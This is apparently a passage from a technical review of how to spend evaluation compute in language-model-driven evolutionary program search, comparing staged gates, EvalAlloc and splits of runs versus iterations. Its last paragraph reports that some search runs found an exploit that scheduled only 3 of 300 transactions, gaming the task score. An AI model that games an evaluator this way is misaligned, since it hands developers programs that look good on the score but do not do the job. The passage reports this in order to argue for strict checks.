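The gate probably saved very little time in the run that produced the published policy. That run started from a strong policy and took about 8.5 minutes per iteration. A candidate that goes through both tests takes 6.5 to 9.5 minutes, so most candidates seem to have passed the first one. A fixed threshold rejects fewer candidates as the population improves, so it saves less time.

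*RLDISCOVER* gives a larger figure, a factor of 15.3. Evaluating 230 candidates took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for training them all in full. The five finalists, at about 5.8 GPU-hours each, account for a third of the 87. But a search doesn't have to evaluate that many candidates. A simpler search with a matched budget fully trained only 13 and averaged 0.700 across eight problems, fairly close to the complete system's 0.731, and it scored higher than the complete system on four of them.

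The staged system's advantage was clearer on the four problems that used SAC, the algorithm its thresholds were tuned for, where it scored 0.784 and the simpler search scored 0.700. The simpler search also lacked two of the staged system's other features, so staging may explain only part of the difference. A fifteenfold saving on a fixed pool of candidates therefore does not imply that a search will reach a given quality with the same saving.

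Luo and colleagues ran and compared complete searches, so their savings are easier to interpret. Their method, EvalAlloc, tests the first ten candidates on all 300 tasks and later ones on 60, then uses successive halving to pick the winner. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with cost measured as the share of all possible task runs.

| Evaluation | Score with ShinkaEvolve | Cost | Score with AdaEvolve | Cost |
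|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 0% | 59.1 | 0% |
| Successive halving after an unguided search | 67.8 | 22% | 64.0 | 23% |
| Random half of the tasks | 69.1 | 42% | 68.9 | 49% |
| Gate cascade | 69.5 | 47% | 70.1 | 56% |
| All tasks | 69.7 | 84% | 70.9 | 99% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8 | 44% | 72.3 | 46% |

The differences among the last four rows may be noise, since each setting had only three runs and standard deviations reached 11 points on single benchmarks. The safer conclusion is that halving the number of task runs did no visible harm.

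The gate cascade used more runs than its design suggests. It tested each candidate on 20 percent of the tasks and was meant to promote the top quarter to full evaluation, which should have taken 40 to 45 percent of the runs needed to evaluate every candidate fully. It took 55 to 56 percent, so between a third and nearly half of the candidates must have been promoted. One likely reason is that new candidates in an improving search often beat a threshold based on older ones.

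EvalAlloc also gives some evidence on how to divide the budget. With ShinkaEvolve, choosing the winner took about three eighths of the task runs, and skipping that step lowered the average score by 1.7 points. On one benchmark, raising the search's share of the full-evaluation budget from 20 to 40 percent brought no consistent gain. A developer with budget left over might therefore do better to use it to evaluate finalists than to get more precise scores during the search.

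Counting only task runs can understate how much compute a method uses. With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 52 percent as many task runs as full evaluation but 65 percent as many language-model tokens, partly because better scaffolds tended to use more tokens per task. Janus ran 59 percent fewer strict evaluations, but that figure also leaves out the extra tokens it used.

### When one strict stage is enough

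How long the strict check takes often determines whether a second stage is worth building. Liu and colleagues collected validation times for two results from AlphaEvolve and three engineering problems. The last column shows how long 10,000 checks would take if run one after another.

| Strict check | One candidate | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices | 0.7 milliseconds | 7 seconds |
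| Confirm an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions | 0.62 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| Simulate a light-trapping cavity in three dimensions | About 10 hours | 11 years |
| Simulate a network of 6,144 computers | 11 to 27 hours | 13 to 31 years |
| Test a physical battery cell | About 4 days | 110 years |

The first two checks need no faster substitute, because each takes much less time than generating a candidate. For the others, even a few dozen strict checks take a lot of time. The battery test may itself be an approximation, since one version stops after 100 charging cycles and uses the result to estimate how long the cell will last.

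Evaluating a candidate can be slow even when checking its answer is fast. In AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication search, each candidate was a program that had to find a scheme. Running the program took far longer than checking the scheme, which took less than a millisecond, so the evaluation cascade saved time on running weak programs.

### Where staging saves little

When generating a candidate takes much longer than checking it, a faster check saves little time. If generation takes 30 seconds and the check takes two, removing the check would save only about 6 percent. The developer should try to get more from each model call instead. *FrugalEvo* (2026) treats the cost of model calls as the budget and measures how good the best program is at each level of spending. *TurboEvolve* (2026) asks the model for several different programs in one response, so the developer pays for the shared prompt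 only once. If the prompt costs 3 cents and each program 1 cent, four programs cost 16 cents in separate calls but 7 cents in one.

Suppose the cheap score can identify the better half of the candidates but can't rank them within that half. In the normal model, the best of 50 finalists from the better half averages about 2.5. Spending the same total time on 83 strict checks of random candidates gives about 2.4, so computing 10,000 cheap scores brings almost no benefit. A few strict checks among the top scorers would reveal the problem before the developer starts a long search.

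Human review is the bottleneck. If an expert spends ten minutes on each of 50 finalists, halving the time for the cheap score saves 2.8 machine-hours but none of the expert's time. At the same rate, the 400 interim checks would take 67 hours of the expert's time.

In that situation, extra computing can still help if it improves the choice of finalists. By the finalist formula, raising the share of genuine finalists from 10 to 20 percent reduces the number needed for a 95 percent chance of success from 29 to 14, which saves 2.5 hours of expert time. If the expert costs $100 an hour and a machine costs $2 an hour, the developer could spend up to 125 machine-hours on a more accurate automatic check before its cost exceeded the savings.

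### More runs or longer runs

A developer also has to decide whether to use a fixed number of candidates in one long search or several shorter ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three search strategies on five tasks, running each strategy 40 independent times per task, with 200 iterations per run. The strategies were OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which changes its own rule for choosing parents during the search; and AdaEvolve.

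They didn't need new runs to test each split. If M₁ to M₄₀ are the best scores that the 40 runs had reached after t iterations, in ascending order, then the expected best score from k random runs is

Σ Mᵢ · C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(40, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that run i is the best of the k chosen. The table shows the best splits for a budget of about 800 candidates, written as runs × iterations.

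| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling language-model servers | 4 × 196 | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |
| Scheduling transactions | 4 × 198 | 13 × 60 | 19 × 40 |

No single split worked best everywhere. The best strategy also depended on the number of runs. On the cloud-data task, EvoX had the lowest expected score with one run and the highest with 40, so comparing single runs would have led to the wrong choice for a budget of 40 runs.

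The choice of split hardly mattered for EvoX on the server task, where going from one full-length run to 40 raised its expected score only from 26.254 to 26.256. The recommended splits were also chosen and scored on the same 40 runs, which favors combinations that did well by chance. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to predict the best split without first exploring the grid.

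The problem is more serious in the transaction task, where two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the exploit that schedules only 3 of the 300 transactions, and OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45. Short runs appear to work better for AdaEvolve, but this probably reflects how early the exploit appeared. One AdaEvolve run had a 5 percent chance of including that exploit, and ten runs had a 44 percent chance. A developer who adds runs and keeps only the highest score therefore needs to budget for strict checks on the best programs from several runs.
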